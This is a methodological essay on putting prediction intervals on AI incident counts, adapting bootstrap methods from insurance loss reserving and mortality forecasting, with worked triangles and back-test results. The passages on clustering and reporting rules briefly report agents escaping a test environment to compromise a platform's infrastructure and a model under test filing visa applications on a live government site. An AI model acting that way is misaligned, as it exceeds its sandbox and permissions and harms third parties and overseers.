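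The levels are ranks, so a "5" is worse than a "4", but the step from 4 to 5 is not necessarily the same size as the step from 1 to 2. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) uses an export of 1,498 incidents, each with 30 ratings (ten types of harm, each rated for direct, indirect and inferred effects). It measures how the ratings are distributed across the levels instead of treating them as amounts.

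That avoids a false total but is easy to misread. Environmental harm ranks highest on their concentration index because nearly all its ratings fall in the lowest level. They warn that a high value does not mean greater severity.

Adding the scores requires weights, and the weights largely determine the answer. Abraham and colleagues had 33 self-driving incidents rated negligible, 39 minor and 3 substantial, and chose weights of 1, 3 and 10. Other choices are just as defensible:

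| Weights | Total score | Share from the three substantial incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 120 | 8% |
| 1, 3, 10 | 180 | 17% |
| 1, 10, 100 | 723 | 41% |

A bootstrap of any one of these totals would show its sampling variation but not the sixfold difference between the totals. A worse problem is that the ratings measured national-security impact, so neither the fatal Tesla crash of 2016 nor the fatal Uber crash of 2018 counted as severe. An older scale in the AI Incident Database gives the same rating to all incidents in which people "were or were almost" gravely injured or killed, so a near miss can score as highly as a death.

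### One fault, many incidents

Paeth and colleagues point out that when a chatbot has millions of users, even a small chance of a false answer can affect thousands of people. If harms caused by the same fault are treated as independent, the prediction interval will be too narrow.

Suppose a forecaster expects 100 incidents. If the incidents are independent, the 90% interval for the count is about 84 to 117. If instead about ten faults cause ten incidents each, the interval is about 50 to 150. The average is the same in both cases, but the variance is ten times as large in the second.

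A bootstrap could allow for this by resampling faults, each with all its incidents, but it is hard to know which incidents share a fault. Paeth and colleagues note that reports of repeated car accidents often contain no technical details to distinguish them. The AI Incident Database has proposed linking "variants", which are incidents that involve the same system, similar harms and the same causes.

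The self-driving counts show little sign of clustering. Their monthly variance was 0.75 and their mean 0.62, and the two would be equal under a Poisson distribution. This is only weak evidence that the incidents were independent, because editors may already have merged repeated failures into one entry. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts Anthropic's disclosure in October 2026 that a model under test had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live US government website. Recording these as 20 incidents would make the counts clustered, while recording them as one would keep the clustering out of the counts and make the dependence part of that incident's severity.

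### Reporting rules in late 2026

New reporting rules could raise p without any change in harm. The main rules as of December 2026 are narrow, and most keep the reports confidential.

| Rule | Who must report | Status | Public reports? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California DMV rules | Companies testing self-driving cars | In force | Yes |
| California SB 53 | Developers of frontier AI models | In force | Not required |
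| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | In force | Not required |
| New York RAISE Act | Developers of frontier AI models | From 1 January 2027 | Exempt from public records law |

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California officials said the break-in fell below the state's reporting threshold, according to GovAI's September policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. OpenAI notified the EU authorities. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude that the break-in was reportable under EU law but that future incidents may not be.

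New York's AI safety law will require reports within 72 hours. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) describes the law's reporting thresholds, which include a material risk of more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or of over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Loss of control over a model also counts if it causes death or bodily injury. Forecasters should expect few such reports, perhaps none in some years, and a bootstrap is of little use when every recorded count is zero.

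There is no comparable federal statute. Hoefer reports that in October 2026 the White House's AI task force said developers must disclose incidents immediately, and it assigned an official to design a process. The federal practices published that month are voluntary. Fischer and Presta (2026) wrote in *AI Goes Off Script* at the end of November that companies still decide how, when and what to report. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the European Commission has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

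The present rules are therefore likely to add few entries to public databases, except when a company or journalist reveals a case. Article 73 of the EU AI Act also requires incident reports for high-risk AI systems. It covers many more uses of AI, but it does not require authorities to combine or publish the reports.

GovAI recommends mandatory reports of near misses and of incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. If regulators adopted this and published the reports, recorded incidents could jump even in a year when harm fell, and a growth curve fitted to the counts would treat the jump as a trend and project it forward. A forecaster should therefore keep the mandatory reports as a separate series. Where they overlap with the existing record, the ratio of the two counts would give a rough estimate of p for the harms that the rule covers.

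## Insurance claims: the bootstrap and its record

Editors keep adding past incidents to the AI Incident Database, so a forecast that starts from its latest totals starts too low. Insurers have had this problem for much longer, because many claims reach them years after the accident. They have a standard method for estimating the claims still to come and a bootstrap for putting an interval around the estimate. Researchers have run the bootstrap on thousands of old claims triangles whose outcomes are now known, and the outcomes fell outside the intervals far too often.

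### Claims that arrive late

Actuaries call claims that have occurred but have not yet reached the insurer "incurred but not reported". An insurer has to hold a reserve of money for these claims and for known claims it has not finished paying. Over four decades, reserves that turned out too small were the most common cause of financial impairment among US non-life insurers, accounting for about 40% of cases.

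The usual estimate comes from the chain-ladder method, which assumes that each year's claims come in at the same pace as earlier years' claims. The method is simple enough that several people may have invented it independently. According to *Stochastic Loss Reserving Using Bayesian MCMC Models, 2nd Edition* (Meyers, 2019), the name probably goes back to R. E. Beard, who promoted the method in the early 1970s as a consultant to the UK Department of Trade.

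Suppose an invented incident database has these cumulative counts:

| Year of incident | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 100 | 160 | 176 |
| Year 2 | 120 | 170 | |
| Year 3 | 200 | | |

The empty cells are in the future. Between their first and second years on record, Years 1 and 2 together grew from 220 incidents to 330, a growth factor of 1.5. Year 1 then grew from 160 to 176, a factor of 1.1. If the later years follow the same pattern, and nothing arrives after the third year, then

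- Year 2 will reach 170 × 1.1 = 187, with 17 incidents still to be recorded, and
- Year 3 will reach 200 × 1.5 × 1.1 = 330, with 130 still to be recorded.

That makes 147 incidents in all. The correction matters most for the trend. Raw counts grew by 18% from Year 2 to Year 3 (170 to 200), but projected totals grew by 76% (187 to 330), so a growth curve fitted to the raw counts would miss most of the rise. The 147 incidents have all happened already, so Year 4 needs a separate forecast.

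Insurers usually apply the same arithmetic to amounts paid instead of counts, using ten years of history. Meyers prints one such triangle, for a commercial car insurer at the end of 1997, and the insurer's eventual payments. For accidents in 1997, the chain-ladder method projects $3.2 million of further payments, but the insurer paid $2.7 million. For all the unfinished years combined, it projects $6.6 million, but the insurer paid $7.4 million. An interval is useful because projections can be wrong by this much.

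### The bootstrap on six cells

The most popular method is the over-dispersed Poisson bootstrap. The actuaries Peter England and Richard Verrall set out its best-known form in 2002. It is a residual bootstrap, and it assumes that the number of new entries in each cell has a variance equal to its mean times a scale parameter, φ. An ordinary Poisson count has φ = 1, and a larger φ means more scatter.

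1. Convert the cumulative counts into new entries. Year 1 has 100, 60 and 16, Year 2 has 120 and 50, and Year 3 has 200.

2. Calculate fitted values by starting from each year's latest cumulative count and dividing backwards by the growth factors. For Year 1, 176 / 1.1 = 160 and 160 / 1.5 = 106.7, so the fitted new entries are 106.7, 53.3 and 16.

3. Calculate the Pearson residual for each cell, which is the gap between the actual count C and the fitted value m, divided by the square root of m:

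r = (C − m) / √m.

4. Estimate the scale parameter. The squared residuals add up to 2.43. The model has five parameters (three yearly levels and two growth factors) for six cells, which leaves one degree of freedom, so φ = 2.43 / 1 = 2.43.

5. Multiply the residuals by √(6/1) = 2.45. This reverses the shrinkage of residuals that Hesterberg describes.

| Cell | Actual | Fitted | Residual | Adjusted residual |
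|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1, first year | 100 | 106.7 | −0.65 | −1.58 |
| Year 1, second year | 60 | 53.3 | 0.91 | 2.24 |
| Year 1, third year | 16 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Year 2, first year | 120 | 113.3 | 0.63 | 1.53 |
| Year 2, second year | 50 | 56.7 | −0.89 | −2.17 |
| Year 3, first year | 200 | 200 | 0 | 0 |

6. Resample. Draw six adjusted residuals with replacement, and make an artificial count m + r√m in each cell. Suppose the draws, in the order of the table, are 1.53, 0, −1.58, −2.17, 2.24 and 1.53. The artificial counts are then 122.5, 53.3 and 9.7 for Year 1, 90.2 and 73.5 for Year 2, and 221.7 for Year 3.

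7. Refit. The artificial triangle has growth factors of 1.60 and 1.06, and it implies 161 incidents still to come, 9 from Year 2 and 152 from Year 3.

8. Add process variation. For each future cell, draw a number from a gamma distribution with the projected mean and a variance of 2.43 times that mean. The three future cells might come out at 12, 118 and 23, which makes 153.

9. Repeat steps 6 to 8 10,000 times, sort the totals and read off the percentiles.

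A first-order approximation gives the totals a standard deviation of about 37 and a 90% interval of roughly 90 to 210. If the growth factors and yearly levels were known exactly, process variation alone would give a standard deviation of 19 and an interval of about 116 to 178.

Neither interval is credible, because six cells are only enough to show how the method works. The scale parameter φ depends entirely on the difference between Year 1's growth from its first to its second year (60%) and Year 2's (42%). If Year 2 had reached 192 instead of 170, both would have grown by 60%, every residual would be zero, and the bootstrap would produce a single number with no uncertainty. With normal errors and one degree of freedom, a 90% confidence interval for φ would run from about 0.6 to about 600.

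The growth factor of 1.1 is also estimated from a single observation, the 16 incidents that Year 1 gained in its third year. The fitted value for that cell necessarily equals the actual count, so the cell adds a zero to the pool of residuals and provides no information about scatter. An insurer's triangle with ten years in each direction has 55 cells and 19 parameters, which leaves 36 degrees of freedom, a workable number but still not a large one.

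### When every assumption is true

Two UK working parties of actuaries tested the method in 2007 and 2008 on simulated data that met all of its assumptions. *Back-Testing the ODP Bootstrap & Mack Bootstrap Models* (Shapland, 2019) reports their results. Outcomes exceeded the bootstrap's 99th percentile 2.6% of the time instead of the expected 1%, and larger triangles did not improve the result.

The working parties also tested Thomas Mack's 1993 method, an alternative to the bootstrap that calculates the standard error of the chain-ladder forecast by formula. With ten years of data, outcomes exceeded the method's 99th percentile 8.4% of the time. Even with 100 years of data, which no insurer has, they exceeded it 2.1% of the time.

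In *Mack Reserve Ranges*, slides for an actuarial meeting, Murphy (2007) suggested four reasons why Mack's method failed. The formula for the standard error is an approximation, the rule for the variance in the last development period may give too low a figure, the normal or lognormal distribution may have tails that are too thin, and regressions tend to fit the past too closely to predict well. Actuaries later added a bootstrap to Mack's model. In *Bootstrap Consistency for the Mack Bootstrap*, Steinmetz and Jentsch (2023) proved that it reproduces process uncertainty correctly only if the user has chosen the right family of distributions, and that it generally gets the distribution of the parameter uncertainty wrong.

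So even on ideal data, the far tail of these methods' predictions is too thin, and we should expect outcomes to exceed the predicted 99th percentile more than 1% of the time. But a rate of 2.6% is a small error compared with the errors on real claims.

### Homeowners insurance, 1989 to 2002

Early tests on real claims were small. For one of them, in 2011, Glenn Meyers and Peng Shi used 50 companies at a single date. In 2014 Jessica Leong, Shaun Wang and Han Chen published a much larger test. They took US insurers' triangles of paid claims as they stood at the end of each year from 1989 to 2002, ran England and Verrall's bootstrap on each, and kept the forecast for the latest accident year, meaning accidents in the year just ended. They then found where the amount the company paid over the following nine years fell in the forecast distribution. For example, one company's homeowners claims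 from 2000 went on to cost $38 million, the 91st percentile of its forecast.

If the intervals were right, about a tenth of companies would have outcomes above the 90th percentile and a tenth below the 10th. For accident year 2000, 46 of 75 companies had outcomes above the 90th percentile, instead of the expected seven or eight. For accident year 1996, 45 of 76 had outcomes below the 10th percentile.

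All 14 accident years together gave 1,038 cases. About 20% of outcomes were above the forecast's 90th percentile and 30% were below its 10th, so an interval meant to cover 80% of outcomes covered about half. If the forecasts were centred correctly and the errors were normal, coverage that low would imply a true standard deviation about 1.9 times the reported one.

The 1,038 cases are much weaker evidence than 1,038 separate tests would be, because companies missed together and in the same direction. The sample is closer to 14 yearly observations, and neighbouring years share most of their conditions. The figure of one half could easily have been 40% or 60% in a different period. Payments for the last two accident years were also incomplete, and the researchers estimated the remainder. The results for 1996 and 2000 are hard to reconcile with sound intervals, because if errors were independent,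 the chance of 46 companies in 75 exceeding the 90th percentile would be practically zero.

The researchers repeated the test on six other lines of business, including workers' compensation and commercial car insurance, and most of the intervals were again too narrow. In private car insurance and medical liability, the forecasts were also too high on average. Two changes to the data did not fix the narrow intervals. Using insurers' estimates of reported claims instead of payments still left the workers' compensation intervals too narrow, and using 20 years of history instead of ten widened some homeowners intervals and narrowed others.

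Something more specific than the reserving cycle, in which insurers as a group set aside too much for several years and then too little, probably pushed up the homeowners claims of 2000. The cycle affects insurers' own published estimates, whereas the bootstrap centres on the chain-ladder estimate. For accident year 2000, final costs across all seven lines were 12% above the insurers' first estimates, but the plain chain-ladder estimate for the industry was about right. Long-running lines such as workers' compensation also drive the cycle more than homeowners insurance does.

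### Thirty thousand triangles

Shapland repeated the exercise on a much larger scale, with 30,707 sets of triangles from 1,679 companies in 16 lines of business. The forecasts date from 1996 to 2004, and Shapland compared each with the next nine years of payments. The eight models were six versions of the England and Verrall bootstrap, a weighted mixture of the six, and the bootstrap version of Mack's model.

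All eight gave distributions that were too narrow. The Mack version did worse than the standard bootstrap, in line with the working parties' results. Some results ran against what one might expect:

- Forecasts for older accident years, with fewer payments left to predict, were no better calibrated than forecasts for the latest year.
- Adding up all the accident years did not help either. If the errors in different years were independent, some of them would have cancelled.
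- Some of the first simulations gave absurdly wide distributions, because a small count in the first column can produce an enormous growth factor. Shapland limited these, as an actuary would in practice, and the overall results got worse. Some of the apparent coverage had come from intervals that were too wide to be useful.

Two changes did help. Combining payments with insurers' estimates of reported claims brought the spread clearly closer to the right one. (The repair that failed for Leong, Wang and Chen applied the payments method to those estimates alone.) The weighted mixture of six models also did better than their individual results would suggest, presumably because it includes some of the uncertainty about which model is right. Some of the six had only rough default settings, so the mixture could probably be improved.

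Shapland's remedy is to compare the bootstrap's standard deviation with a benchmark, which is the typical standard deviation for companies of that size and line of business, raised by 75.5%. That factor of 1.755 is close to the 1.9 implied by the homeowners results. For one commercial car insurer, the standard deviation was 7.9% of the unpaid total under the standard bootstrap, 16.6% under the combined version, and 21.5% under the benchmark.

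Shapland chose the factor to fit the same database that revealed the problem, and the benchmarks are proprietary, so other researchers cannot easily check them. Even the best factor did not make the percentiles uniform, because widening a distribution does not move its centre.

In the benchmarks, the standard deviation rises from 21.6% of the unpaid total to 30.5% for a company with a tenth of the premiums. If claims were independent, it would rise by a factor of √10, to about 68%. Most of the spread therefore does not average out as a company grows.

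### Independent and systemic risk

Leong, Wang and Chen explain their results with a distinction between independent and systemic risk, taken from a 2008 report by Australian actuaries. Independent risk is the randomness of individual claims, which averages out over many claims. Systemic risk, such as a jump in building costs or a court ruling that raises compensation, does not average out.

Suppose a forecast total has an independent error of 5% and a systemic error of 19%, which combine to a standard deviation of about 20%. With four times as many claims, the independent error would halve to 2.5%. A bootstrap that captures only the independent error would then give 2.5% instead of 5%, while the real error stayed near 20%.

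The data include past shocks, but the bootstrap doesn't capture them well. The model fits a level for each accident year and a growth factor for each stage of development, and these absorb much of the effect of a past change in conditions. The bootstrap resamples the remaining residuals, which are mostly independent noise. It also draws them one at a time, so if every cell in a year was high, those residuals aren't resampled together.

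Shapland objects that this diagnosis understates the method's faults, and divides systemic risk into external risk, which comes from changes in the world, and internal risk, which comes from the chain-ladder method itself. The method multiplies whatever is in the first column. In the invented triangle, if Year 3 had 20 extra incidents in its first year by chance, the method would add 33 to the year's projected total. It would also add more process variation, because it ties the variance to the projected mean. The division is useful because a forecaster can reduce internal risk by choosing a better model, but no model would have predicted an external change such as a court ruling.

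### Two corrections

Leong, Wang and Chen proposed two ways of adding the missing uncertainty. The simpler one works like this:

1. For each company and year in the back-test, divide what the reserve should have been by the mean of the bootstrap forecast. A ratio of 1.13 means that claims cost 13% more than forecast.
2. Fit a distribution to these ratios. For homeowners insurance, the researchers chose a gamma distribution that averages 0.98, with a standard deviation of 19%.
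3. Multiply each simulated total from the bootstrap by a random draw from that distribution.

With this correction the percentiles were evenly spread. This is weak evidence that the correction works, because the researchers fitted the ratios to the same years they used to test it. The hackathon team did something similar when it widened its intervals until all three test years fell inside. The researchers sensibly chose a period with one upswing and one downswing of the reserving cycle, but that is still only one cycle. The ratios also include each company's own chance variation, so the method counts some independent risk twice.

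The other correction, which uses a formula called the Wang transform, tries to move the centre as well. It first stretches the bootstrap distribution to give it heavier tails. Then it changes the percentile of every amount x from F₁(x) to

F₂(x) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(F₁(x)) + βλ),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function, λ is a shift for the accident year and β measures how closely the company has followed the industry in the past. If βλ is −0.5, the amount that used to be the median becomes the 31st percentile, so the whole forecast moves up.

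Choosing λ is difficult. The researchers already knew the outcomes when they set it for each past year to the value that made the percentiles most even. In workers' compensation, λ closely followed the insurance market cycle. Its correlation with the final ratio of losses to premiums was −0.87, but that ratio is also unknown at the time of the forecast. Shapland points out that an actuary would have to guess the current position in the cycle.

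Shapland also objects that λ raises the variance in years when it should lower it. This seems to be a misreading, because in the published formula λ shifts the distribution and the separate stretching step widens it. But the objection about the cycle alone makes the transform hard to use in a forecast.

For a new field like AI incidents, only the simpler of the two corrections is realistic. It requires a judgement about the typical size of past forecast errors, but not about the direction of the next one.

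### The 2026 reply: right spread, wrong centre

Robin Van Oirbeek and Tim Verdonck report in *Conditional Prediction for Macro-Level Claims Reserving* (2026) that the bootstrap does account for uncertainty about how bad each accident year really was. They had set out to show that it ignored this uncertainty, especially for recent years with little data, because they thought, as all these tests naturally suggest, that the bootstrap leaves something out of its calculation of spread.

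Their count model gives each year an underlying level, which varies randomly from year to year. The number of claims is a Poisson draw around that level, and each claim then falls into a development year at random according to a fixed pattern. Suppose N claims from a year are on record so far, and they are a share F of the eventual total. If the forecaster knows nothing else about the year's level, the variance of the number still to come has two parts:

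- N(1 − F)/F from process uncertainty, and
- N(1 − F)²/F² from uncertainty about the year's level.

For Year 3 of the invented triangle, N is 200 and F is 1/1.65, or 0.61. The two parts are 130 and 84.5.

The bootstrap produces both. Its final random draw supplies the process part. Resampling the year's latest count and projecting it forward supplies the part for the level, which is what Van Oirbeek and Verdonck had expected to be missing. Refitting the growth factors adds a third part, for uncertainty about the pattern. Multiplying each by the scale parameter of 2.43 gives the following figures for the whole invented triangle:

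| Source of variance | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Process | 357 | 27% |
| Level of each year | 209 | 16% |
| Growth factors | 769 | 58% |
| Total | 1,335 | |

The square root of the total is the standard deviation of 37 given earlier. The growth factors dominate because so few cells determine them.

Van Oirbeek and Verdonck then tested the theory by simulation, with up to 500 ten-by-ten triangles for each of five settings and an average of 2,000 claims a year. The settings ranged from no variation in the underlying level between years to a standard deviation as large as the mean. Coverage of the bootstrap's 95% intervals stayed between 93.6% and 96.4%. It should have fallen to about 86% if the bootstrap ignored the variation between years.

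The result holds when the variance of a cell is proportional to its mean, as the bootstrap assumes, which limits its relevance to harm totals. When the researchers simulated amounts of money whose variance grew with the square of a year's level, coverage fell from 92.2% to 82.1% as the years became more unequal. With heavy-tailed amounts, coverage was 86.2%. The negative binomial distribution that the hackathon team used for AI incidents also has a squared term in its variance, so the favourable result may not hold for counts either.

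### What a misplaced centre looks like

If the spread is right under the count model, something else must explain why the bootstrap failed on real claims. In the first edition of *Stochastic Loss Reserving Using Bayesian MCMC Models*, Meyers tested the bootstrap on paid claims and found that it predicted the outcomes badly. Van Oirbeek and Verdonck, following Meyers, attribute this to the centre of the forecasts, since both the bootstrap and Mack's model overstated the expected total. The model that fixed this allowed for changes in how fast insurers settle claims.

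The invented triangle shows how this can happen. The growth factors imply that 61% of a year's incidents are on record after one year. If the editors worked faster in Year 3 and recorded 80% of its incidents in the first year, the 200 incidents would grow to 250, not 330. The number still to come from Years 2 and 3 together would then be 67 instead of 147, which is below the bootstrap's 90% interval of about 90 to 210. The resampling is done correctly, but it can't account for the faster recording because both earlier years are from before the change.

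Van Oirbeek and Verdonck also measured how a misplaced centre affects coverage. They used the Bornhuetter–Ferguson method, which takes the expected total for a year from outside the triangle instead of multiplying up the first count. With the correct outside figure, 95% intervals covered 86.2% of outcomes and were about half as wide as the chain-ladder intervals. Coverage fell to 37.4% when the outside figure was 20% too low, and to 59.8% when it was 20% too high. Five more years of data made almost no difference.

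This explanation is more compatible with systemic risk than it first appears. In the second edition, Meyers used 200 triangles that all date from the end of 1997, chosen from insurers whose business had not changed much. With a single date, an industry-wide change in conditions looks like a bias in the method. Leong, Wang and Chen had 14 dates, and the error went one way in 1996 and the other way in 2000. When results are averaged over many years, intervals centred too high in some years and too low in others look just like intervals that are too narrow.

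Meyers offers three possible explanations for the failures: the insurance world may change too much for any single model to capture, better models may exist, or the data may lack crucial information, such as whether an insurer changed how it handles claims. The second edition reports Bayesian models that do better on these triangles, which counts against the first explanation, though Meyers warns that the models still need testing on other periods. That warning deserves more weight than the improvement, since a model that corrects for one year's shift may not work for other years.

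### What this changes for incident totals

The 2026 result means that a forecaster of AI incident counts does not need a new resampling method. Adding an allowance for good and bad years to this bootstrap would count the same uncertainty twice. The effort should go into estimating the centre of the prediction interval, which involves two separate tasks.

Forecasters can correct for the part of the shift that shows up in the data. A forecaster who saved a copy of the incident database each year-end could build a real triangle and check whether recent incidents are entering the database faster than older ones did, which the hackathon team's part-year adjustment could not show. A triangle would also show events such as Atherton's search through Kosovo's local media, which added old incidents in a burst. The chain-ladder method would treat such a burst as part of the normal pace and project it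 onto later years.

The rest of the shift is unpredictable, so a random factor like the one for homeowners insurance has to widen the interval. Each repeat of the simulation should apply one draw of the factor to every category of incident. With a separate draw for each of seven equal categories, a 19% error would shrink to about 7% of the total, and the interval would leave out most of the systemic risk. Drawing the factor afresh each year has a similar effect. Over five equal years, a 19% error would shrink to 8.5% of the total, whereas an error that persists would remain at 19%.

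The 19% figure comes from a mature line of insurance and concerns claims from accidents that had already happened, so it is better treated as a minimum for AI incidents that have not happened yet. Even one year ahead or less, the hackathon model's forecasts for 2023 and 2025 were too low by about a fifth. A factor of this kind also covers only shifts of the size seen in past forecasts. Larger shifts need separately weighted scenarios, and kinds of harm absent from the record need a separate allowance.

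## Mortality: bootstrap intervals for deaths by age

The random factor for homeowners claims came from only 14 years of forecasts, but demographers have death records going back a century or more. They can use these records to measure the errors that forecasts would have made one, five or twenty years ahead, and build prediction intervals from those errors. In tests on death rates, such intervals have come much closer to their stated coverage than intervals calculated from a model alone. Using them for a total over several years requires an extra step.

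### From a hundred ages to one trend

A mortality forecast needs a death rate for every age, which means about a hundred series for each sex. Most current methods reduce them to a few trends, following a model that Ronald Lee and Lawrence Carter published in 1992:

ln m(x,t) = a(x) + b(x)·k(t) + ε(x,t).

- m(x,t) is the death rate at age x in year t, meaning deaths at that age divided by the mid-year population of that age.
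- a(x) is the average log death rate at age x over all the years.
- k(t) is an index of the general level of mortality in year t.
- b(x) is how strongly the log death rate at age x responds when k changes.
- ε(x,t) is the residual, the part that the rest of the formula misses.

Doubling every k and halving every b would leave the formula unchanged, so Lee and Carter made the b's add up to one and the k's add up to zero. They estimated both with principal component analysis, which finds the pattern across ages that accounts for the most variation between years.

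Only k then needs a forecast. Lee and Carter used a random walk with drift,

k(t) = k(t−1) + d + e(t),

where d is the average yearly change and e(t) is a random shock. Putting the forecast of k back into the first formula gives a death rate for every age. If b is 0.01 at age 70 and k falls by 2 a year, the death rate at 70 falls by about 2% a year and is 18% lower after ten years. A shock to k moves all the ages at once, so the model includes systemic risk from the start.

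A single trend can describe past mortality closely, but that doesn't guarantee good prediction intervals. Shang (2016), in *Mortality and life expectancy forecasting for a group of populations*, found that one component captured more than 98% of the variation in the UK's total mortality by age since 1922. Shang, Booth and Hyndman (2011), in *Point and interval forecasts of mortality rates and life expectancy*, compared ten variants of the Lee–Carter method in 14 countries, and all ten underestimated the variability of death rates even one year ahead. Rob Hyndman and Shahid Ullah's variants, which smooth the rates across ages and use six components instead of one, were more accurate.

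### Resampling past misses

Shang and Haberman (2019), in *Forecasting age distribution of death counts*, describe a bootstrap that adds uncertainty in two stages, first to the trends and then to the ages. For a forecast h years ahead, it works like this:

1. Go back to each past year in turn, forecast the trend h years ahead, and record the miss.
2. Draw one of those misses at random and add it to the current forecast of the trend. Do the same for any other trends.
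3. Rebuild the ages from the trends.
4. Add a residual drawn at random from the model's past residuals.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 1,000 times and read off the percentiles at each age.

The misses used to build an interval must come from forecasts over the same horizon. In a random walk, the error variance after ten years is ten times the variance after one, so a ten-year interval built from one-year misses would be less than a third as wide as it should be. An error in the estimated drift makes this worse, because it adds to the miss every year.

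Unlike the insurers' bootstrap, this procedure never refits the model. Uncertainty about the parameters enters only through the past forecast errors, which are slightly too small because the age patterns are estimated from the whole fitting period, including years after each past forecast. An alternative method, which Bergeron-Boucher and colleagues published in 2017, refits the age patterns and trends each time, as the insurers' bootstrap does.

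### The 2025 life-table study

*Bootstrap prediction intervals for the age distribution of life-table death counts* (Shang, 2025) applied the first kind of bootstrap to life tables. A life table shows how many of 100,000 newborns would die at each age if one year's death rates applied throughout their lives. The deaths at the 111 ages always add up to 100,000, so fewer deaths at one age mean more at another. The seven shares in the hackathon team's AI forecast also had a fixed total.

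To remove it, Shang takes the log of the deaths d at each age u and subtracts the average log across ages:

X(u,t) = ln d(u,t) − average of ln d(·,t).

X can take any value, so ordinary forecasting methods work. Afterwards, Shang takes exponentials and rescales the results to add up to 100,000.

Zeros are a problem because they have no logarithm. In the life tables they came from rounding at ages 110 and over, so Shang recalculated the deaths to more decimal places. A kind of AI harm with no recorded incidents in a year has a real zero, which extra decimal places can't remove. *Constructing prediction intervals for the age distribution of deaths* (Shang and Haberman, 2025) uses another transformation, based on the running total of deaths from the youngest age upwards. This works with zeros, but kinds of AI harm have no natural order, so the forecast would depend on the order in which the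 forecaster listed them.

The forecasting model in the 2025 study is a dynamic factor model:

1. Take the change in X from each year to the next, which removes the long-term trend.
2. Find the main age patterns in those changes, either one or six. The calculation is "dynamic" because it also uses correlations between different years.
3. Measure how strongly each pattern appears in each year of the original data. This gives a series like k(t) for every pattern.
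4. Test whether what is left over is still correlated from year to year. If it is, extract another one or six patterns from it.
5. Forecast each series and resample its misses at the right horizon. Then add the leftovers from a randomly chosen year, and convert the result back to deaths.

In the last step, Shang draws one year's residuals for all ages together, whereas the earlier bootstrap drew them separately for each age. Drawing them together is better for any total across ages, because a bad year can raise deaths at many ages at once. The dynamic calculation probably matters less. In *Dynamic principal component regression*, Shang (2019) found that it improved forecasts one year ahead but made only a marginal difference at longer horizons.

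Shang tested the method on Australian data for 1921 to 2020 and UK data for 1922 to 2021. For each country, Shang fitted the model to the first 80 years and forecast the next 20, then added a year to the fitting data and forecast the remaining 19, and so on. This gave 20 forecasts at one year ahead, 19 at two years, and one at 20 years. The table shows the coverage of 80% intervals, averaged over the 20 horizons.

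| | Shang's bootstrap, six patterns | Shang's bootstrap, one pattern | Refitting bootstrap, six patterns | Refitting bootstrap, one pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian women | 73% | 74% | 97% | 96% |
| Australian men | 82% | 60% | 90% | 81% |
| UK women | 89% | 86% | 96% | 87% |
| UK men | 84% | 56% | 84% | 51% |

With six patterns, the coverage of Shang's method missed the 80% target by an average of 6 percentage points across horizons and populations. The refitting bootstrap missed by 12 points, mostly because its intervals were too wide. With one pattern, Shang's method missed by 16 points and the refitting bootstrap by 15, so Shang's method had no advantage. The number of patterns kept mattered at least as much as the choice of bootstrap.

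Using six patterns worked best one year ahead. At longer horizons, coverage fluctuated in Australia and tended to rise above the target in the UK. With one pattern, coverage for Australian women was too low at short horizons and too high at long ones, so the 74% average understates how far coverage was from the target at individual horizons.

Even a century of data provides little evidence about long horizons. The 20-year-ahead result comes from one forecast of one year. Deaths at the 111 ages in that forecast are correlated, much as the homeowners claims were, yet the averages give that forecast the same weight as the 20 one-year-ahead forecasts combined.

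The study also can't show how uncertain a death toll is, because every life table contains exactly 100,000 deaths. Forecasting actual deaths requires multiplying the death rate at each age by a forecast of the number of people alive at that age.

### Scoring the width

The 2025 study measures coverage but not width. A common way to judge both is the interval score, which is the width of the interval plus a penalty if the outcome falls outside:

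score = width + (2/α) × distance outside,

where α is the share of outcomes that the interval is meant to miss. For a 90% interval α is 0.1, so each unit outside costs 20. If the interval is 42 to 78 and the outcome is 81, the score is 36 + 60 = 96. An interval of 38 to 82 would have scored 44, and lower is better.

In their 2019 work on Australian life tables, Shang and Haberman used this score to compare methods over horizons of 1 to 20 years. These are their average scores for 80% intervals:

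| Method | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Six components, resampled misses | 232 | 371 |
| Six components, refitting bootstrap | 278 | 700 |
| Hyndman–Ullah | 262 | 727 |
| Lee–Carter | 517 | 1,273 |
| Separate random walk with drift for each age | 703 | 783 |

The first method's lead grew with the horizon, but its score depends heavily on how one extrapolates the trends. In the first four rows, Lee–Carter uses a random walk with drift and the other methods use exponential smoothing. With a plain random walk, the six-component method scored 986 for women, worse than treating each age separately. The researchers recommended exponential smoothing after seeing these results, so a forecaster who had to choose in advance might have done worse.

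A simpler approach is to leave the model alone and set the width from past misses. In their 2025 paper, Shang and Haberman split the data into three periods. They fit the model on the first, widen or narrow the intervals until they cover the right share of the second, and test them on the third. The hackathon team also tuned its intervals to past misses, but it had no third period. For Australian death rates from 1999 to 2020, 80% intervals had this coverage:

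| Years ahead | Tuned, women | Tuned, men | Model-based, women | Model-based, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 85% | 75% | 74% |
| 5 | 84% | 93% | 73% | 56% |
| 10 | 88% | 98% | 69% | 49% |
| 20 | 93% | 92% | 65% | 49% |

The model-based intervals, which assume normal errors, were reasonable one year ahead but got worse at longer horizons. The tuned intervals erred in the safer direction, though an 80% interval that covers 98% of outcomes is far too wide. Tuning also uses up data quickly. In the paper's main example, 48 years of Japanese life tables left only two past forecast errors for setting the width of the intervals 15 years ahead.

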